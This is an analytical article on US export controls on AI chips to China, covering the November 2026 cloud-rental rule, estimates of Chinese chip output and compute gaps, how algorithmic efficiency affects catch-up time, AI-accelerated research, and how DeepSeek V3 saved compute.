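Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent almost any number of Nvidia's best chips. The licence requirement for buying them depended on where the buyer and its ultimate parent company were headquartered. BIS introduced this test in November 2023. It restated the test in May 2026 because some exporters had become unsure whether it still applied after the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba therefore needed a licence to buy an H200, but a Singapore company could buy the same chip and rent it to Alibaba.

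Grunewald points out that there is sometimes little difference between renting and owning. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China.

*Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian trade report that draws on the South China Morning Post, estimates that Chinese companies rent 1 million H100-equivalents of foreign compute in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast appeared in October, before BIS issued the new rule. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), published in May, estimated that rentals may add more than 60% to the compute Chinese companies have at home. Rented chips would then make up at least three-eighths of the total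 (0.6 ÷ 1.6).

All estimates of rented compute are limited by missing data. King notes that researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China makes and acquires, but cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. As far as she knows, they don't tell the US government either. Analysts have to work from known data-centre projects and reported contracts, and guess how much of each site a Chinese tenant uses. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, a US agency was still trying to map these rentals in August, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had drawn attention to them.

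Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests three reasons Washington may have left cloud rental open to Chinese technology companies: it let the US government see what they were doing, earned money for American cloud companies, and gave Washington something it could later threaten to withdraw. That threat is more credible for rented chips than for sold ones, because a data centre can end a customer's access without having to recover the chips.

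### What the November 2026 rule changes

The November 2026 rule extends the parent-company test from the owners of chips to their users. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides a "significant" volume of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the companies' ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Exporters and data centres must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

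According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s, or only about 214 of the stronger B300s. That is a small cluster by current standards, so the rule covers almost any site on which a Chinese lab could train a leading model.

Data centres that are networked to share work count as one. If a data centre buys chips for another purpose and later starts to serve Chinese customers above the limit, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if they had no part in the original export.

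A second part of the rule targets diversion by requiring a licence to send controlled chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS can add countries, and it warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt from this part if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a country licence, but it needs a licence under the first part if it serves Chinese customers above the limit.

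One of the rule's two large gaps is its exemption for commercial recommendation systems, which BIS doesn't regard as the same threat to national security. But these systems are a major use of compute for companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, and the same chips can usually train a language model. So BIS will have to find out what tenants run, which is harder than finding out who they are.

The other gap is in the United States, because Nvidia isn't exporting chips when it sells them for use in an American data centre. The Carnegie Endowment notes that this holds even if the buyer is a subsidiary of a foreign company, and that BIS has few tools to control who uses the chips remotely. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Some of the demand that the rule pushes out of Southeast Asia could therefore move to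 American data centres.

Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they may face restrictions on future exports. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule could be close to a ban or mostly a reporting requirement. It may also face legal challenges. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rental arrangements contestable.

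Companies reacted before BIS had decided anything. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Some operators that had rented space to Chinese companies reportedly want to get rid of their Nvidia chips, and banks have suspended lending for such projects. If these reports are right, the rule is already slowing the growth of rented compute. The reports don't show that any Chinese company has lost access to chips it was already using.

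### Chips made in China

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced chipmaker, produces most of the processors for Huawei's AI chips. SMIC doesn't disclose how many advanced processors it makes, so outsiders estimate the number from how many machines it owns, how fast they run, and what share of the processors work (the yield). The yield is the least certain of these inputs because only SMIC and its customers know it.

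Estimates of China's chip output can sound contradictory. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) argue in *The Lithography Loophole* that China's several hundred older lithography machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end processor dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) in 2026. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a range of only 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei's output in the same year.

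Both can be right. Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two dies in one package, and its reported speed gives it a TPP of about 12,500, so matching a B300 takes between four and five of them. The upper end of Feith's range is therefore about 720,000 910Cs, or 1.4 million dies. In H100-equivalents, his range is roughly 140,000 to 360,000 at 8 bits.

High-bandwidth memory now limits Huawei more than processors do. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows.

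But Epoch AI also expects each gigabyte of Nvidia's memory to support much more arithmetic. Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte grows from nearly 3 times in 2026 to 9 times in 2028. The two ratios have to be multiplied to compare total output:

- 2026: 73 × 3 ≈ 220, or slightly less because the second ratio is below 3
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks by a factor of almost seven, while its lead in total compute only about halves. Epoch AI also considers a scenario in which Huawei smuggles in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028. Huawei would have 11 times as much memory, and its output would rise from about 1% of Nvidia's to about 11%. The extra memory would help, but by then the weakness of each chip would also be a serious limit.

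The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. Huawei's long-term response is LogicFolding, a design that stacks circuits vertically to fit more of them into the same area without finer manufacturing. Epoch AI doesn't expect any Ascend chip to use it until 2030.

Fedasiuk and Torres think Huawei will be able to make huge numbers of advanced chips unless Washington and its allies act soon. They want a presumption of denial for lithography tools throughout China, limits based on what a tool can do instead of who buys it, and restrictions on servicing machines already there. Their case is strongest for the years after 2028, since more dies won't produce many more AI chips until the memory supply improves. The November rule makes it harder for designers with Chinese parent companies to have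 their chips made abroad. Foreign chip factories must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip, and these designers now have fewer ways to prove otherwise.

Satellite images provide a separate check on domestic supply. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and supplies them with 170 megawatts. The estimate is based on the site's cooling equipment, company statements and the efficiency of Ascend chips. The site would reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), also by Epoch AI, puts Horinger at about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

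Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, well above what an H100 server draws. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power use raises costs more than it limits growth. The comparison with Colossus 2 is more useful for judging the largest single training run each country could host than for judging national totals. By that measure the ratio is about 14 to 1. Most estimates of the overall gap are lower because Chinese companies also have many smaller sites and chips abroad.

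### How much of the gap depends on enforcement

Rhodium Group tries to combine these sources. It compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. This differs slightly from comparing American and Chinese developers, because the American total leaves out chips that American companies have abroad, and a chip in Virginia that a Chinese company rents counts toward both totals.

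Rhodium Group finds that the gap between US and Chinese computing power in 2027 would double, from 6 to 12 times, if Washington strictly enforced the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences. If US compute is the same in both cases, these measures would halve the compute available to Chinese firms. Without them, half of Chinese firms' compute would therefore come through routes that Washington could close.

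The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that US compute stays the same. If every chip China lost went to an American data centre, the routes would need to supply about 46% of Chinese compute for their closure to double the gap. In Rhodium Group's other scenario, the gap is 7 times in 2027. Compared with that scenario, strict enforcement removes about 42% of Chinese compute.

Grunewald similarly finds that diverted and rented chips probably make up almost half of Chinese AI compute. The half that Rhodium Group considers closable must also consist almost entirely of these chips, because there are so few licensed H200s. The two estimates support each other, but they may share some data.

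The estimates for individual sources are not very consistent with each other. If Chinese companies rent 1 million H100-equivalents, and rentals add 60% to what they have at home, they have about 1.7 million at home and 2.7 million in all. Half of that is just over 1.3 million, and subtracting the rented chips and the licensed H200s leaves only about 300,000 diverted chips. The SemiAnalysis figure implies about four times as many. Either the SemiAnalysis figure is too high, or China has considerably more compute than the other estimates suggest.

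Projections for 2030 are much more uncertain. Rhodium Group combines each policy with slow or fast growth in Chinese chip production. In the transactional scenario, Washington directs Chinese demand for rented compute to the large American cloud companies and closes the unregulated routes. The table shows the resulting gap, with Chinese compute as a share of US compute in brackets.

| Policy | Slow growth in Chinese chips | Fast growth in Chinese chips |
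|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times (20%) | 3 times (33%) |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times (6%) | 5 times (20%) |

Rhodium Group calls domestic production the dominant variable under strict enforcement. Once the foreign routes are closed, Chinese companies have little except domestic chips. Their compute is 6% of the American total if those chips are scarce and 20%, more than three times as much, if production grows quickly (bottom row). In the transactional scenario, fast domestic growth raises their compute by only about two-thirds, because they also rent compute.

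Policy still matters as much as production in absolute terms. If US compute is the same in all four cases, fast growth in domestic chips adds 13 or 14 percentage points under either policy. Choosing the transactional policy over strict enforcement adds about the same. A government that wants a wide gap in 2030 therefore has to restrict both China's access to foreign compute and the tools and memory that Chinese factories need. Enforcement works sooner, because a data centre can cut off a tenant within months, while a new chip or memory factory takes years to reach full output.

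Rhodium Group thinks a mix of the two policies is more likely than either alone, so the 2030 gap could fall anywhere in the table's range. The size of the gap would not by itself determine how far Chinese models are held back, because their quality also depends on how well developers use the chips they have.

### The data that would settle it

The most useful missing figure is how much compute cloud companies rent to customers with Chinese parent companies. ChinaTalk argues for a "Know Your Customer" scheme, like the checks banks make, and says that Washington can't properly enforce its existing rules without one. The November rule may supply some of this information, because data centres that apply for licences before the February deadline will have to tell BIS which Chinese customers they serve. The applications won't cover rentals below the limit, recommendation systems that are exempt,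 or data centres in the United States.

To trace diverted chips, investigators would need to match the serial numbers of chips Nvidia has sold with those of chips seen running at known locations. An independent audit of the largest buyers in Southeast Asia would be a good start, and could show whether 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips were actually missing. Customs agencies could also record AI servers separately from ordinary ones, which would remove much of the guesswork from the trade statistics.

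Domestic output is the hardest part to verify, because the best evidence is inside Chinese companies. Analysts would need to know SMIC's yield on Huawei's processors and how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei has in stock or can buy in China. Satellite images can show how many chips Huawei has installed at a site like Horinger, but they reveal little about how many it will be able to make in 2028.

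## Whether better algorithms can make up for fewer chips

A developer with few chips can still build a strong model by using them efficiently, and the methods for doing so have improved quickly. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). Part of the drop came from cheaper chips and the rest from better algorithms. How much better algorithms weaken the export controls depends on how much of each improvement reaches the side with fewer chips.

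### Measuring a method in chips

If method A reaches a given performance with compute C, and method B reaches the same performance with C/f(C), the compute-equivalent gain of B over A is defined as f(C).

Earlier work treated the gain as a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write it as a function of C because a method may save more on a large training run than on a small one, a possibility that matters a great deal for export controls.

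### Why a shared gain does not close the gap

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of efficiency gains. Under the access effect, a given level of performance takes less compute, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given amount of compute produces a better model, so the developers with the most compute benefit too.

Suppose an American developer has 700 units of compute, a Chinese developer has 100, and better methods make every unit three times as effective each year. After about 21 months, the Chinese developer's 100 units are as effective as 700 were at the start, so it can match the American developer's original model. By then the American developer's 700 units are as effective as 4,900 were at the start, so the ratio is still 7 to 1.

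The general formula is short. If the compute gap is G and methods improve by a factor of g each year, they improve by g^t in t years. The developer with less compute reaches the other's original level when g^t equals G, so

t = ln(G) / ln(g).

Rhodium Group's estimates for 2027 include a sevenfold compute gap, and a twelvefold gap with strict enforcement. If better methods cut the compute required by a factor of 3 each year, China would take about 21 months to cover the sevenfold gap and 27 months to cover the twelvefold gap. At a factor of 5 each year, it would take about 14.5 and 18.5 months. In this calculation, China therefore reaches a fixed target four to six months later with strict enforcement. The time needed grows with the logarithm of the gap, so each doubling of the gap adds only the time it takes better methods to halve the compute required.

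The formula assumes that both sides' compute stays constant, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs at about 5 times a year. If a Chinese developer's training compute grows by a factor of c each year, the time becomes ln(G) / (ln(g) + ln(c)). With g = 3 and c = 5, the developer closes a gap of 7 in less than nine months. With c = 2, it takes 13 months. If American runs grow at the same rate as Chinese ones, this time is also a permanent lag, since the Chinese developer matches each new American model that many months later. A sevenfold gap in compute can therefore mean a lag of well under a year, even if Chinese developers aren't unusually good at improving efficiency.

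The calculation also assumes that both sides spend the same share of their compute on their best model. If a Chinese lab put 20% of its chips into one run and an American lab put in 10%, a sevenfold gap would shrink to 3.5-fold. At g = 3, the Chinese lab would then need under 14 months to close it instead of 21, but it would have fewer chips left for its customers and other research. The gap could also be wider. If each country used its largest known site for a single run, the 14-to-1 ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger would take about 29 months to cover.

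The formula also assumes that everyone gets new methods at the same time, which Pilz and colleagues give reason to doubt. OpenAI published the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods now spread mainly through leaks, job changes, independent rediscovery and published models. If American labs keep a method worth a factor of 2 to themselves, a sevenfold gap in chips acts like a fourteenfold one, which at g = 3 adds almost eight months to the delay.

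The access effect is a serious problem when the controls aim at denial. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 10 in a little over six years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

Efficiency gains that all developers share can close the gap between those with more and less compute on tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with more compute can't get much further ahead. Pilz and colleagues note that face recognition also has very low error rates. A state that mainly wants to recognise faces may already have all the compute it needs for training, although it still needs chips to process its cameras' footage. But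 in direct contests such as financial trading, a developer with a slightly better model can win most of the reward.

### How fast methods improve

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and others compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. At that rate, algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient each year, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3 times. The compute needed for image recognition halved at almost the same rate, every nine months.

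The main weakness of this estimate is that newer models used both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could reduce the total gain over the decade about tenfold. Spread over ten years, even a tenfold reduction would only lower the yearly gain from just under threefold to just over twofold.

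In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) try to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. They combine 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then compare models within three of Meta's Llama families, each of which includes models of different sizes trained with the same methods. Only compute differs within a family, so the differences in score show how much capability extra compute adds. They attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better methods.

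Ho and his co-authors' central estimate is that algorithms become 6 times more efficient each year, but their range runs from 1, which means no improvement, to 50. At 50, a developer would close a sevenfold gap in six months, and at 1 it would never close it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of model family, and each family has only four models. The two older Llama families imply yearly gains of 4 to 5 times, while the Llama 3.1 family implies 20 times. Ho and his co-authors distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. When they follow the models with the most efficient methods, rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rises to 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

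Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use a larger sample of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They find that methods available across the industry made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last parts of that period, which is roughly a 3.5-fold gain each year.

The table shows what the central estimates mean for the catch-up time, if compute stays constant.

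| Estimate | Gain per year | Months to cover a gap of 7 | Months to cover a gap of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 2.7 | 24 | 30 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5 | 19 | 24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 13 | 17 |

These estimates measure slightly different things, and none is precise. For training, an efficiency gain of 2.5 to 6 times a year seems the most reasonable range. At that rate, China could match any given American model in one to two and a half years without extra chips, provided that developers with few chips gain as much as those with many.

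### Methods that pay off at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested that condition by looking for the sources of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, which the 2024 estimate implies was about 22,000-fold. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

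When they also tested the changes together, the saving was a factor of 7.9, not the 21.7 they would get by multiplying the separate savings, because some of the improvements overlap. Including published estimates for things they couldn't test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Their explanation is that the biggest improvements save far more compute on large runs than on small ones. The most important was the switch in 2017 from an older design, long short-term memory (LSTM), to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. They trained both at increasing sizes and found that the transformer's compute advantage grew from about 8 times at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of 352 times.

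The other improvement was a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. It makes little difference to small runs but reduces the compute needed for a run of 2023 size by a factor of 3.7. Including a factor of 2.6 for everything else, the combined gain is about 3,360-fold. The two methods that depend on scale account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale, which gives each doubling equal weight. The combined gain is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and is equivalent to efficiency growing 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, a sevenfold gap would take 31 months to close.

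By the same estimate, a decade of algorithmic progress made a very small training run of 10^16 operations only about 20 times more efficient. If the gain rises steadily between that size and the size of a 2023 run, a developer with one seventh of the compute gets roughly half the gain. On this view, algorithmic progress has made the compute gap matter more, because a sevenfold gap in chips now produces as large a difference in performance as a 14-fold gap would have with the old methods.

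There is little evidence for this at the scale that matters. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion, about 14,000 times as many. The figure of 352 is extrapolated from tiny models and is sensitive to how well the older design, the LSTM, was set up. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs carefully since 2017, so better settings might narrow the difference. The experiments also leave out changes in training data, which may be a major source of progress, and all developments after 2023, including those in reinforcement learning.

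The result is also hard to apply to China because Chinese labs already use transformers and train at sizes where transformers work very well. The transformer helped developers with large budgets most, but Chinese labs now have large budgets by the standards of 2017. The result would favour American labs in future only if the next big methods also depend on scale and pay off at sizes that American labs can reach and Chinese labs can't.

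Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, are more hopeful for the side with fewer chips. They also distinguish methods that need scale from methods that don't, and they tested some of each on small models of two sizes. The methods that don't need scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times, while the others made the smaller models worse. They conclude that hardware restrictions can slow progress but can't prevent all of it. That is surely right, but few defenders of the controls claim otherwise. A gain of 3.5 times would still leave a twofold gap if the original gap were sevenfold, and American developers can use the same methods.

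Mertens and colleagues have the advantage of studying real models instead of extrapolating from tiny ones. They find that compute explains 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. The best model at the end of their period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used about 5,000 times as much training compute as the best at the start, a Llama 2 model, while shared methods added a factor of only 7.5.

Better methods mattered much more at lower levels of capability. In the same data, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. So the developers with the most compute stayed ahead at the top, while older capabilities took far less compute to reach, as Pilz and colleagues predicted in 2023.

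The regression that Mertens and colleagues use also gives a rough estimate of how much a compute gap lowers scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The scores are adjusted for guessing. If one developer scores 80%, a rival with equally good methods but a seventh of the compute would score about 67%, and a rival with a twelfth would score about 63%.

Those differences are smaller than the ones skill can make. Among models from the same company, those near the top in efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those near the bottom, partly because some models were specialised or tuned for the test. Still, a careful developer can beat a careless one that has many more chips, though it is unlikely to beat the best American labs this way because they are careful too.

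These results rely on outside estimates of compute for several of the large closed models, including GPT-4.5, although the pattern remains without them. The sample also excludes models that reason at length before they answer, which have driven much of the progress since late 2024.

### Gains from longer thinking

One argument is that reasoning models favour developers with few chips, because a developer can let a smaller model work on each question for longer instead of doing an enormous training run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much training compute, which is more than a sevenfold gap. Epoch AI finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models also suit the H20, which is weak at training but good at inference.

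American labs use the method too, so it doesn't close the gap by itself. It also shifts computing from training to use. A training run happens once, but longer thinking takes extra computing every time somebody asks a question.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that longer thinking lets a developer train a model with 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, but adds 3 × 10^15 operations to each answer. The added operations would cancel the saving in training after 30 billion answers. A popular service that gives a billion answers a day would reach that total in a month, while a military laboratory that asks 10,000 questions a day would take thousands of years.

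The argument is therefore strongest against denial. A government that wants a very capable model for a few important tasks can run it for as long as each task requires, and the controls are unlikely to leave it without enough chips for that. But longer thinking makes a chip shortage worse when a model is deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Reasoning models also still need training compute, because developers produce them with reinforcement learning.

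Methods that reduce the computing needed for each answer let a company serve more people with the chips it has. If Chinese companies are turning customers away for lack of chips while American companies have enough, the Chinese companies will gain more new users when both adopt such a method. But American companies can still use the computing power they save to let models reason for longer or to run more copies of them.

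There is also no clear evidence that inference methods improve faster than training methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that the two have improved at similar rates once the effect of cheaper hardware is removed. The inference figure is based on two tests and a small group of open models over a short period, so it could easily change.

### Whether finding new methods takes chips

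Researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments. If those experiments need a lot of compute, the controls slow China's algorithmic progress as well as its model training. The calculations so far leave out this effect, because in them algorithms improve each year regardless of who has the chips.

Methods that improve large AI models can take little compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked up how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 methods found in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no compute, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers only had to check that they ran faster. Even the transformer was developed on a single machine, with eight GPUs that were slower and years older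 than the H100.

Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. The compute used to develop a typical new method grows about 2.5 times a year, and on current trends the median method would need around 1,000 H100s by 2028. That is less than one part in 2,000 of China's total compute, estimated in the previous section at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents.

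Barnett's figures leave out most of the computing that research requires, as he acknowledges. He counts the experiments in the paper that introduced each method, but not the failed ideas before it or the later tests that showed it worked on large models. He also had no data on the methods that American labs keep secret. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method which depends on scale may look mediocre in a small test, so a lab with few chips might discard a very good idea. Barnett's caps show what a lab could have discovered with eight chips, but give little indication of how soon.

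The best recent evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from Anthropic, an American lab. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed, and only 1.4 times if the comparison includes other labs' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

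The details suggest that better software still depends on chips rather than replacing them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must be for overall progress to double. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding those methods takes compute for experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally, researchers must be four to nine times as productive. Because the easiest ideas are found first, Cotra settles on about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

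Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. Kwa (2026), of METR, is more cautious. Staff at Anthropic were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but he infers only that AI coding tools had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the code is as good as before.

In Cotra's model, making researchers ten times as productive only makes methods improve about three times as fast, because experiments hold them back. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company in this position would also buy more compute for experiments. He uses a formula in which progress in methods is proportional to

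labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With the extra compute included, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

The same formula implies that a Chinese lab with equally good researchers and a seventh of the research compute would find new methods at about 42% of the American speed. With a twelfth of the compute, it would find them at about a third of the American speed. To match the American speed with a seventh of the compute, it would need almost five times as much research labour. China has many AI researchers, so human labour could once have covered part of that difference. But AI systems now do a growing share of the work, and they run on chips. If they did all of it, a lab with a seventh of the compute would also have a seventh of the labour, and would find methods at a seventh of the speed.

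The exponents are assumptions, and the METR study can't confirm them because it looked at only one lab, which has plenty of compute, and so can't show how a lab without it would fare. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic bought more chips as its research sped up, it may have avoided a compute bottleneck only because it could get more. A Chinese lab might hit that bottleneck immediately.

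Chinese labs can use methods that others publish, so the computing power needed to discover those methods hardly matters to them. But American labs are becoming more secretive. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. As American labs keep more methods private, Chinese labs have to rediscover more of them with their own chips.

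Barnett is probably right that the controls can't keep China from finding any particular method, since a single experiment takes little compute. But the controls probably reduce how many ideas Chinese labs can try at once, and this handicap is likely to grow as AI takes over more of the research.

### Experiments that would settle it

A direct test of whether gains depend on scale would compare a training method from 2023 with one from 2026 at several sizes, for example from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. If the newer method cut the computation needed by the same factor at every size, the simple catch-up formula would hold. If the gain grew as fast as Gundlach's figures imply, it would be nearly 30 times as large at 10^25 operations as at 10^21, a difference too large to mistake for noise. The largest runs would be expensive, but the biggest current training runs already exceed 10^26 operations,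 so a frontier lab could afford the comparison. A government that bases its policy on the answer could also pay for it.

A lab could test whether discovering better algorithms takes compute by dividing its researchers and AI agents into two similar groups and giving one group a seventh of the chips for six months. It would then test every method they found at full scale, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Tadepalli's formula predicts that the smaller allocation would cut progress by more than half if both groups had the same amount of labour. Barnett's figures suggest a much smaller loss. The lab could also run the experiment once with human researchers and once with AI agents, counting the agents' own computing against the limit, to see whether automation makes chips more important.

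Anthropic may already have part of the answer in its internal data on staffing, compute and model progress, which METR has seen. A public version of the bottleneck analysis would show whether research slowed when teams had to wait for chips.

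## What Chinese developers have achieved with restricted hardware

DeepSeek's R1 did more than any other model to persuade people that clever engineering can make up for missing chips. DeepSeek published it on 20 January 2025 under a licence that let anyone copy and reuse it, and its test scores were close to those of the best American models. DeepSeek made R1 by using reinforcement learning to further train V3, a language model it had released a month earlier. It estimated that training V3 had cost only $5.6 million. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), technical commentators credited R1's low cost to its architecture, its heavy use of reinforcement learning, and engineering ingenuity under pressure from the export controls.

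### How DeepSeek V3 saved computing

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, which is a word or part of a word. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. Most layers of V3 instead contain 256 small blocks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The router sends the token to the eight experts with the highest scores, and one more expert processes every token. Developers call this design a mixture of experts.

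Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to correct it. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about 220 billion operations per token. A model that used all 671 billion would need 18 times as many. V3's real saving in compute is smaller, because that model would also learn more from each token.

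In exchange, the design needs more memory and networking. Every expert takes up chip memory even when no token uses it, and tokens have to move between chips to reach their experts. The networking was a problem for DeepSeek because it trained V3 on H800s, whose links Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rule. Its engineers hid much of the delay by having each chip compute on one batch of tokens while exchanging another.

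DeepSeek also shrank the memory that V3 needs for attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens. Each layer stores a set of numbers for every earlier token, and the chip has to reread them all to generate each new token. With V3's 128 attention heads, the original transformer design would store 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek trained V3 to compress them into 576. Many developers were already using a more compact format that stores 8 × 128 × 2 = 2,048 numbers, about 3.6 times as many as V3. The compression mainly makes inference cheaper, especially on long texts.

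The third saving came from doing most of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. An H800 handles these twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and they take up half the memory. But an 8-bit number can have only 256 different values, so rounding errors can ruin a long training run. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that one large value didn't cause the smaller values near it to be rounded to zero. It also added up the results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at 16 or 32 bits.

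### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 breaks the training down into H800 hours:

- 2.664 million hours to train on 14.8 trillion tokens
- 0.119 million hours to extend the model to longer texts
- 0.005 million hours for the final tuning

The total is 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the work took about 57 days.

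The sum leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek stated at the time. It also omits salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. The chips would have cost about $70 million at the average price Megaspeed paid. The reinforcement learning that produced R1 was a further expense, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. Research is probably the largest omission in terms of compute. Epoch AI finds that final training runs used less than half of research and development compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese labs that disclosed their spending before they went public. If DeepSeek followed the same pattern, research and training for V3 together used more than twice the published amount of compute.

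The $5.6 million figure is reasonable to compare with the cost of another model's final training run, but not with an American company's annual budget.

DeepSeek's H800s were legal to export when it bought them, because BIS didn't control the chip until November 2023. V3 is therefore a test of the early rules, which let China buy chips with the fastest arithmetic on the market but slower links between chips. It is weak evidence of what DeepSeek could have done under a complete ban. Judging by peak speeds, the same training run on 2,048 H20s would have taken more than a year.

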